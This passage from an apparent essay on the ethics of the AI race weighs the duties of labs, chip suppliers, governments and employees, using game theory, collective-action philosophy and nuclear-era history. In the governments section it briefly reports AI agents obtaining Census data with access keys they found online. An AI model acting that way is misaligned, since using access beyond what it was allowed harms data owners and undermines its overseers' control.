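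The responses in December were more specific. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, who sits on China's strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace, but called for mandatory reporting of incidents. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident, so that they could start using the notification system they announced after the September summit between Trump and Xi. It isn't clear whether that system is working.

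So even critics of a slowdown accept some duties for followers. A follower can report accidents and open its tests to inspection without falling further behind. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer offers one template for limits on development itself. It gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and richer countries later set up a fund to help them. Ten years would be far too long in AI, but a treaty could forbid everyone from training models beyond a certain level of capability. The leader would reach the limit first and have to stop, while followers could go on catching up, which would eliminate the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

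### What suppliers owe

Every leading laboratory needs advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. Nvidia's main Chinese rival, Huawei, will supply only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

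By Young's parameters, chip makers have a lot of power and privilege, because they sell to everyone in the race and profit whoever wins. But their power is hard to use. If Nvidia refused to serve a careless laboratory, the laboratory could rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company or turn to another designer. We might also not want a chip maker to decide which laboratories get to compete. A more reasonable duty for suppliers is to find out who uses their chips, report very large purchases and help build tools for checking whether a laboratory is keeping to a limit. Cloud companies can do some of this more easily, since they know who is renting their machines.

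Governments can restrict supply by law. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Before that, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

The licensing rule restricts only one side of the race, so whether it makes the race safer depends on what the other side does with the extra time. If the American lead grows from six months to nine and American developers spend the extra three on safety, the rule has helped, but if they carry on at full speed, it has only lengthened their lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, defends extending the lead because it buys time to manage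 risks and gives influence in negotiations. That defence commits its supporters to using the time to manage risks. The controls may also make negotiations harder, since Chinese commentators treat them as evidence that the talk of safety isn't sincere. A rule limiting everyone's computing power would be easier to defend to Beijing, though much harder to pass in Washington.

### What governments owe

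Only governments can make every company in a country test for longer, and only they can remove legal obstacles to companies coordinating. They can also negotiate with each other and send inspectors. McKeown's argument about powerful agents therefore applies to them more than to anyone else. But governments are racing too. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Democrats have used similar language. Senator Chuck Schumer, quoted in the law and national security publication Lawfare, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

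There is a serious argument that a government's first duty is to stay ahead, because it acts for its citizens and has no right to gamble their safety on a rival's good faith. Some people expect AI to decide wars. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagines the leading country's robot factories turning out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, recommended that the United States and its allies keep as large a lead as possible. Anthropic adds that democracies should lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI.

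Even if we accept all of this, it doesn't follow that a government should let its companies go as fast as they can. A country that is ahead can stay ahead by moving as fast as its rival, or more slowly if the rival is copying it. A government's duty to protect its citizens also covers dangers from companies at home. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, and that those agents obtained Census data with access keys they had found online. A government that tolerates a serious risk of catastrophe to stay ahead endangers its own citizens too, along with foreigners who had no say in the decision.

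Any government can also make this argument. If Washington and Beijing both act on it, they will be in a security dilemma, and each should look for the least threatening way to protect itself.

A government that isn't ready to slow down can still prepare to do so. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither step would reduce the US lead, so a government that refuses to take them can't blame its refusal on the race.

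### Rating five participants

The table rates five participants in the AI race on Young's four parameters. The ratings are illustrative, and a question mark means the rating is open to serious dispute.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in slowing the race | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American laboratory | High | High | High? | Medium? |
| Chinese laboratory close behind | Medium? | Medium | Low? | Low |
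| Chip maker | High? | High | Low | Medium |
| US government | High | High | High? | High |
| Chinese government | High? | Medium | High? | High |

The interest column is the most disputed. Amodei's company has a strong interest in slowing the whole race if he is right about the dangers, but if Ma is right, it only wants its rivals to slow down. Both governments have a strong interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would kill their own citizens, but Trump and Gao speak as though falling behind were the greater danger. A Chinese laboratory would gain little from a slowdown that kept it in second place, and more from one that let it catch up.

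People disagree about how much power each party has partly because they disagree about what to count. The follower has more power if American developers hurry mainly because of its open models, and less if they are mostly racing each other. A chip maker has a great deal of power if we count what it could do with government backing, but only a moderate amount if we don't. The Chinese government can order its own laboratories to slow down, but without advanced chips it has less influence over the American ones. The leading American laboratories are few and their heads have publicly agreed about pacing, but competition law may prevent them from acting on that agreement together.

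The five would rank differently under each climate principle. The leading laboratory would come first by contribution, because it sets the pace, and the chip maker by benefit, because it earns money from every competitor. The US government would come first by ability to pay, because it can slow all its companies at once and has the computing power to recover. The chip maker's position depends most on which principle we choose, and the US government's depends least, because the government has a great deal of power, privilege and collective ability even if we accept Trump's view of its interests. A low rating for interest would not excuse it either, since Young used that parameter to identify who would have to apply the pressure.

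## What a participant owes while its rivals keep racing

A participant that accepts its share of the duty to change a race still has to decide how to behave until the race changes. Thomas Hobbes discussed the general problem in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that reason requires people to keep their agreements and seek peace, but that without a government nobody can count on others to do the same. Anyone who kept these rules while everyone else broke them would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. So Hobbes held that we are always obliged to want the rules to take effect, but obliged to act on them only when we have enough security that others will too.

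Hobbes's argument excuses racers less than it seems to. He adds that someone who is assured that others will keep the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war. He also thinks that if one side has already kept its part of a bargain, the other must keep its own. If laboratory B has finished the twelve weeks of testing it promised, laboratory A can no longer say it fears being cheated. Hobbes was also writing about people who might be killed, whereas a company that loses some hospital contracts is not ruined. And his argument takes no account of the patients, who bear much of the risk and have made no bargain with anyone.

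A participant whose rivals are racing can hold back anyway, hold back if the rivals do too, race while working for an agreement, or leave. Philosophers have mostly compared these options in writing about poverty and climate change.

### Doing one's share when others don't

Suppose a famine would end if every well-off person gave 5 percent of their income, but half of them give nothing. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the other half need not give 10 percent to make up for it. In his view, we have to do our fair share of helping, which might be a lot, but others' failure to do theirs can't increase what morality demands of us.

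In the prisoner's dilemma between the two laboratories, A loses one point by restraining itself if B does the same (3 instead of 4) and five points if B races (−4 instead of 1). On a natural reading of Murphy's principle, A need not accept the extra four-point loss, because it results from B's failure to do its part. But A must still accept a one-point loss. If a fifth week of testing would set A back by about that much, A should test for a fifth week even though B stopped after four.

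A common objection is that fairness matters less in an emergency. If two children are drowning and one of two bystanders walks away, most people think the other should save both. Murphy suggests that we may be appalled by the character of someone who saves only one, and not by a breach of duty, but many readers find this hard to accept. A bigger difficulty for races is that Murphy's principle concerns duties to help, whereas a laboratory that sells a badly tested system exposes patients to danger. We don't usually think that people are allowed to do more harm because others are doing it too. So fair shares are a better guide to how much a laboratory must spend on a joint testing centre than to how dangerous its product is allowed to be.

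### Working for an agreement

Baylor Johnson's *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003) concerns resources that many people share and overuse, such as a pasture or the atmosphere. Johnson argues that nobody has a duty to cut back alone. If one herder removes some cows, the others can add more, and the pasture is ruined anyway. Each herder instead has a duty to work toward a collective agreement that would save the pasture. People who focus on cutting their own use may do less for an agreement, because they feel they have already done their part.

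Marion Hourdequin replied in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that we owe both. She argues that integrity requires people who campaign for lower emissions to make an effort to reduce their own, because otherwise their commitments don't fit together. Drawing on Confucian philosophy, she also argues that Johnson imagines people as too separate from one another. Our actions affect what our friends and neighbours think is normal, so restraint can help create the cooperation Johnson wants.

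The argument from integrity is weaker than it looks when applied to a company. It can want a rule for everybody and decline to follow it alone without being inconsistent, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Hourdequin's argument about influence is more convincing, particularly in a race among five companies that watch each other closely. Johnson's case for waiting is strongest where rivals would immediately take over whatever a company gave up.

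In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Elizabeth Cripps distinguishes three duties: to promote collective action, to "mimic" it by doing what a fair agreement would require of us if one existed, and to directly prevent harm or help its victims. She gives priority to promoting collective action and thinks mimicking is often a poor substitute. In the hospital race, lobbying for a twelve-week testing rule would promote collective action, and testing for twelve weeks while rivals don't would mimic it.

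A laboratory's direct duties to the hospitals that use its system are easy to overlook. A laboratory that really can't spend twelve weeks on testing could still tell hospitals exactly what it did and didn't test, help them prepare to work without the system, and keep engineers ready to repair it. None of this requires an agreement with its rivals, and most of it costs little compared with eight weeks of sales.

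The position Johnson recommends is also the easiest to abuse, since any company can race and say it would prefer a treaty. If working for an agreement excuses a company from restraining itself, the company has to work for terms it would dislike, including ones that would make it lose its lead.

Leaving the race can do good or harm, depending on how the remaining rivals respond. A company that leaves may still owe some help in changing the race. The case for leaving is strongest when staying would require a company to do something it could never justify, such as deceiving a regulator.

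### Asking what we should do

All these arguments begin with one participant asking what it should do, given what the others will do. This reasoning can go wrong even when nobody is selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two laboratories' payoffs add up to 6 if both restrain themselves, 2 if both race and 0 if only one races. If each laboratory cares only about the total and expects the other to race, both will race, because 2 is more than 0, and neither will have made a mistake about the effects of its own choice.

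Donald Regan showed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that in cases like this, each person can do what has the best consequences, given what the others are doing, and the group can still produce a worse result than it could have. His solution, cooperative utilitarianism, tells people to find out who else is willing to cooperate, work out what those people could best do together given how everyone else will behave, and then do their own part. If A and B are both willing, both restrain themselves. If B is unwilling, A has nobody to cooperate with and may race, at least if we count only the laboratories' payoffs. If A's restraint would also save patients, and saving them is worth more than two points, A should restrain itself even if B doesn't.

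The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called team reasoning, which the philosopher Natalie Gold has extended. Someone reasoning this way asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the team, and does their part in it. The team's aim need not be moral. Two footballers use team reasoning when each moves to where a pass would help the team. Neither has to predict the other's move by working out what the other expects them to do.

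In a race, a laboratory can't be sure that its rival thinks like this. Bacharach allowed for that in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited after his death, by letting a team plan for the chance that some members won't be reasoning as a team. Suppose that each laboratory does so with probability p, independently of the other, and races otherwise. If team reasoners follow a policy of restraint, there are three possibilities:

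- both restrain themselves, with probability p², and get 3 each;
- only one does, with probability 2p(1 − p), and the payoffs of 4 and −4 average 0;
- neither does, with probability (1 − p)², and both get 1.

The average payoff is therefore 3p² + (1 − p)², or 4p² − 2p + 1. If team reasoners decided to race instead, everyone would get 1. So restraint is the better policy when 4p² is greater than 2p, or when p is more than one half.

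| Chance that a laboratory reasons as a team member | Average payoff | Payoff to a laboratory that does | Payoff to a laboratory that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | −2.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.24 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 1.96 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | – |

At 60 percent the policy raises the average payoff, but all of the gain goes to laboratories that race. Those that restrain themselves expect 0.2, compared with 1 if everybody raced. They expect more than 1 only when p is above five sevenths, or about 71 percent. In the assurance game, where a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, the team's threshold is two thirds. A laboratory thinking only of its own payoff needs to be five-sixths sure that its rival will restrain itself, so thinking as a team makes restraint reasonable at a lower level of trust.

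This makes it important to decide who is on the team. If B counts as a member even when it isn't thinking like one, A should accept a loss for B's benefit at 60 percent. If the team includes only those who cooperate, and they care only about themselves, A should wait for 71 percent. A team of laboratories might also agree on something terrible for everyone else, such as four weeks of testing at a higher price. To avoid that, its members would have to count the patients' interests as well as their own. In the AI race, American companies that see themselves as one team and China as the opponent may slow down together only as far as their lead allows, while a team of all humanity could slow down more.

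The other main objection is that a participant may see no reason to join. Bacharach thought people reason as a team when they see their situation in a certain way, which they don't exactly choose. If so, a company that never thinks of itself and its rivals as "we" hasn't reasoned badly. Sugden thinks that members need some assurance that the others are reasoning the same way, which brings back Hobbes's problem. Regan answers that morality requires us to be willing to cooperate, whether or not we feel part of a group. That seems right when strangers will suffer if we don't, but it won't persuade a company that cares only about its own profits.

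### How many people cooperate when others do

In experiments, many people cooperate if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member. The group as a whole gained, but the contributor lost 0.6, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

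The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Then each filled in a table saying how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The researchers picked one member of each group at random and took that member's real contribution from the table, so a generous answer could cost the student money.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. About 30 percent contributed nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Another 14 percent gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The rest followed no clear pattern. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average of the other three group members.

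Later studies have generally confirmed that conditional cooperation is the most common pattern, although its share varies. Martin Kocher and colleagues (2008) found it in 81 percent of their American participants, 44 percent of the Austrians and 42 percent of the Japanese, with only 36 people in each sample. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk (2018) reviewed 17 replications and found that about three in five participants were conditional cooperators and about one in five were free riders.

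It is less clear what these people were thinking. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) had people play the same game with computers, which couldn't benefit from anybody's generosity. The players behaved much as people do with human partners, so some apparent conditional cooperators may simply misunderstand how to make the most money. The results also concern individuals playing for small sums, whereas companies are groups. A 2003 review of experiments by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups usually compete more than individuals do in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

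Even sincere conditional cooperators may not sustain cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) found that contributions fall over repeated rounds largely because people only partly match what others contribute. Suppose laboratories start with twelve weeks of testing, and at each adjustment they do 90 percent of what their rivals last did. After ten adjustments they are testing for about 4.2 weeks, though none of them tried to get far ahead. A promise to match one's rivals therefore needs a minimum that doesn't depend on them, or an occasional increase in testing by one of the laboratories.

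### Small steps and joint promises

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for taking such steps during the Cold War. One side should announce a series of small concessions, carry them out exactly as announced, and invite the other side to reciprocate. It should continue for a while even if the other side does nothing, but should never give up so much that it can't defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps can be larger.

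In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated Kennedy's initiatives that year as a test of ideas like Osgood's. It was an easy test of those ideas in some ways, because the three governments had been discussing a ban for years and could continue testing underground. The United States was therefore giving up little, which also made the first step possible.

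Some of Anthropic's recent steps look similar. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company postponed a model in November by six weeks to improve its safeguards, partly to encourage other companies to call for a larger halt. Amodei suggested that Anthropic wouldn't simply let its competitors overtake it. Osgood might have advised him to say what Anthropic would do next if another company responded.

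In an assurance contract, each party signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed, so no one has to go first. Suppose A and B, in the prisoner's dilemma, can sign such a contract and an inspector can enforce it. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because without A's signature B isn't bound and will race. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. So A has nothing to lose by signing. Without an inspector, the contract would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, though it might work in an assurance game.

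With more participants, it matters how many signatures the contract requires. If four of five companies are enough, each would prefer to be the one that stays out and still benefits. Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, made a similar complaint about the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. Companies that paused would let others get ahead and still share the benefits of safer development, so he concluded that only enforceable regulation would work. If the contract needs all five signatures, any one company can block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several have refused.

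### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about rivals

Both companies have policies that set out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards, and both mention what competitors do. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

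Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, understandably, because it lets OpenAI become less careful when another company has been careless. But the last condition limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to remain more careful than that company. If two companies both had this clause and judged each other accurately, neither could use it to become less careful than the other, so they couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other. A company without such a clause would have to lower its standards first. The clause's weak point is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

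OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has requirements that don't mention rivals. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development of that model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached that level, and announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this increases the computing power they need by about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the old framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. So a company can accept a real disadvantage under a rule that doesn't require its rivals to act first.

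Anthropic has moved further from unconditional promises. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, separating what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

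Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to Hobbes's argument, though Anthropic adds that the situation hasn't yet arisen.

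An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, a category Anthropic ties to AI that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
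| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second promise is the closest to an assurance contract, but the condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of making a convincing case for safety, the chance that all four do so is only 41 percent. A single careless or secretive company releases Anthropic from this promise. If every company waited for strong evidence about the rest, they could all keep waiting. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying it intends to invest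 in showing others how safe its own work is.

The two promises to delay also leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one can't show that it is safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but that isn't a promise its rivals can rely on. It could promise, for example, to delay by a fixed number of weeks in this situation and continue only if its competitors didn't respond. Such a delay would limit what Anthropic could lose and give its rivals time to respond.

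These terms may soon matter in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told American regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, which its policy uses to define highly capable models. The company based this on what it expects from future models. It said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

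In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to make commitments that a company won't keep, but fears that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An unconditional promise that everyone expects a company to break gives its rivals no assurance. But a company that gives up such a promise should replace it with the strongest conditional promise it could keep, and Anthropic's could be stronger.

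### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, American scientists disagreed about whether restraint should be unconditional or conditional. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether the United States should start an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one, but it could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

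All eight members present advised against the programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed an annex urging the United States never to build the weapon. They saw a chance to provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". They argued that building it wouldn't stop the Soviet Union from doing so, and that if the Soviets used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The committee also recommended producing more material for atomic bombs, so the six weren't proposing to leave the arms race.

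In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the hydrogen bomb even more strongly, as an evil thing in any light, but they wanted the president to "invite the nations of the world to join us in a solemn pledge" not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors. If a state broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. The proposal exposed the United States to a fairly small loss and gave it a way to learn that another state had cheated, though perhaps only after that state had nearly finished a bomb.

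The commission itself voted three to two against a crash programme, but President Truman overruled it and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He reportedly asked his advisers that day whether the Russians could build one and, when told they could, said that the United States had no choice. The American government never offered the pledge, and it tested a hydrogen device of about ten megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953, and one similar in design to the American device in November 1955.

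The Soviet programme had started before Truman's decision, so American renunciation alone would probably not have stopped it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is good evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence against the pledge, because the United States could have proposed it and continued theoretical research while waiting for an answer.

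Waiting might also have been safer than Truman thought. In *The Advisors* (1976), the physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued that the United States could have held back without serious danger. It had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and in November 1952 it tested one of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. York thought even if the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first, the Americans could have followed before the balance of power changed. But York was writing with hindsight, and Truman had to decide without knowing how far the Soviets had got.

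Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and the answer was yes. He had much less evidence about whether they would build it if both sides could agree not to. If Sakharov was right, Stalin would have refused such an agreement or cheated on it, and the United States would have lost little by finding out. Fermi had proposed a pledge not to build the bomb, but he spent part of the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos working on calculations for it.

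## What researchers and employees owe

Fermi went to Los Alamos to work on a bomb he had condemned. Many people inside a technology race likewise contribute skilled work to a race they dislike. They can't stop it, but it would slow down without their work. The philosophers Robin Zheng and Christopher Kutz explain what such people are responsible for in different ways, with Zheng starting from the jobs they hold and Kutz from the projects they join.

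### Pushing at the limits of a job

Zheng (2018) argues in *What is My Role in Changing the System?* that changing an unjust system is part of the job people already have. This responds to a problem with Young's social connection model, which makes it easy for people to agree that a system is unjust but treat changing it as somebody else's job. A social role, such as teacher or engineer, is a set of expectations that come with a person's relationships to others. People enforce these expectations with praise, promotion, complaints or dismissal, but the expectations never settle every detail of how to fill the role. Each teacher therefore has to form an idea of what a good teacher does, which Zheng calls a role-ideal.

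We push at the limits of our roles when we use the access those roles give us to change how other people carry out theirs. In one of Zheng's examples, professors sign an open letter to their university's administration. A dean who already agreed with them, but was under pressure from elsewhere, then has more room to act. Zheng thinks lasting change needs this sort of pressure throughout a system, because when only one part changes, the others tend to push it back to how it was.

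Suppose a test engineer at laboratory A has four weeks to test the hospital system. She can't set the release date, but she can list the tests she has no time to run, ask her manager to show hospitals the list, and join a standards committee with engineers from B and C. If her manager had wanted twelve weeks, the manager can also show the list to the directors.

On Young's account, the engineer is responsible because her work helps cause unjust outcomes. For Zheng, she is responsible because the structure consists of people carrying out roles like hers. She is responsible even if someone else would do the job in her place, because her responsibility doesn't depend on whether her own work makes a difference.

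The model is less helpful when people disagree about what a good researcher does. One person may think a good AI researcher helps the most careful company stay ahead, and another that they slow that company down. Zheng accepts that people can push in harmful directions, but thinks a theory of responsibility only has to require people to take part in such disputes, not settle them. That seems right, but the researcher still has most of the decision to make.

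Some roles are unjust in themselves. Zheng argues that being good at such a role can mean working to abolish it, and that a whistleblower at an intelligence agency may be defending principles the agency has sworn to protect. This argument works best where an organisation claims a higher purpose. The leading AI companies claim one, so their employees can quote the company's mission to a manager who wants to skip a test.

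### Taking part in a joint project

*Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2010, first published in 2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz still holds each of them accountable in some form, because each intended to do his part in the raid. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine doesn't think we should accuse the airmen of homicide, but does think they owe regret and self-scrutiny that someone who stayed at home does not.

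Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* explains that Kutz applies this to employees too. In one example, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also uses them to make land mines. In another, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on research funded by the Defense Department, which will probably use the technology in weapons. Kutz thinks that neither can avoid accountability by describing the work narrowly. If Miriam says "I only work in the lab", she leaves out the project that explains why the lab exists.

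Kutz also thinks Miriam couldn't sustain this excuse psychologically. Pauer-Studer objects that some people deceive themselves very well, and would instead ask whether the excuse fits the rules and aims of the institution. Lawson (2013) widens Kutz's principle so that knowingly taking part in a harm is enough for blame. This matters in AI, where hardly anyone intends a catastrophe but many employees know they are adding to the risk of one.

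Kutz's principle can make engineers accountable for what their own company does, but not for the race as a whole. The engineers at laboratory A share the aim of releasing A's system. They have no such aim in common with the engineers at B, and would be glad if B gave up. Zheng's model covers the race as well, because jobs at all three laboratories are part of it.

Kutz's principle still applies to a safety researcher who says "I only work on safety", just as it applies to Miriam. Taking part makes a person accountable, but it doesn't settle how much blame they deserve.

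### Objecting from inside

An employee who stays and objects keeps a salary, access to information and some chance that managers will listen. But those managers also control where the objection goes. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, ran into this problem in 1945.

On 1 June 1945, with Germany defeated, a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later, seven of the Chicago scientists argued against this in their own *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They claimed no authority on international politics, but thought they had a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

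The Franck Report predicted that, without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed its nuclear weapons. It estimated that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. The report proposed demonstrating the weapon on a desert or barren island before United Nations representatives, then offering to renounce it if other countries did. For readers who thought an agreement was hopeless, it argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start and use the time to build up a stockpile. The report's advice against a surprise attack on Japan therefore didn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

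Within days, a panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Leo Szilard, who had been on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. He wrote to colleagues at other sites that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists who kept quiet about the bomb would have less excuse. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July and signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms announced in detail.

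General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The petition is therefore evidence that internal channels are weak, but it doesn't show whether scientists can persuade a president.

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They lobbied Congress and helped win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946. Speaking out is usually riskier than objecting in private, though AI employees risk less than Szilard would have in wartime. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the story became public, OpenAI let him keep his shares and released other former employees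 from similar agreements. In 2025 California passed a law to protect some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

### Leaving, and refusing some of the work

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, so he left Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Franck Report gave the same fear as the main reason American scientists had started work, yet Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist on the project to resign on grounds of conscience before the bombs fell. He later recalled that many colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they feared for their careers.

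Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project didn't slow it. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he couldn't set them an example. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found in 1957 and at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

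A common argument against resigning is that it leaves the work to the careless. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of whom would object to a rushed release. If ten of the 20 resign, and only one of their ten replacements is as careful, the number of objectors falls to 11. That is a loss if objections ever stop a release. The argument is therefore strong for someone who can block a release or whom the directors trust, and much weaker for someone whose work mainly makes the models more capable.

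The argument that a careful employee can do more good by staying can also justify never leaving, because it seems stronger the worse the company becomes. One safeguard is for employees to decide in advance what would make them leave, and to tell someone outside the company. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left after learning that Germany had abandoned the attempt.

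An employee gives up less by refusing particular tasks than by resigning, and a small group can do it. In 2018 nine Google engineers reportedly refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win military contracts, and Google postponed it. Thousands of employees also protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. To change the whole industry's behaviour, Google's staff would have needed allies at rival companies.

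### Scientists who agreed to hold back

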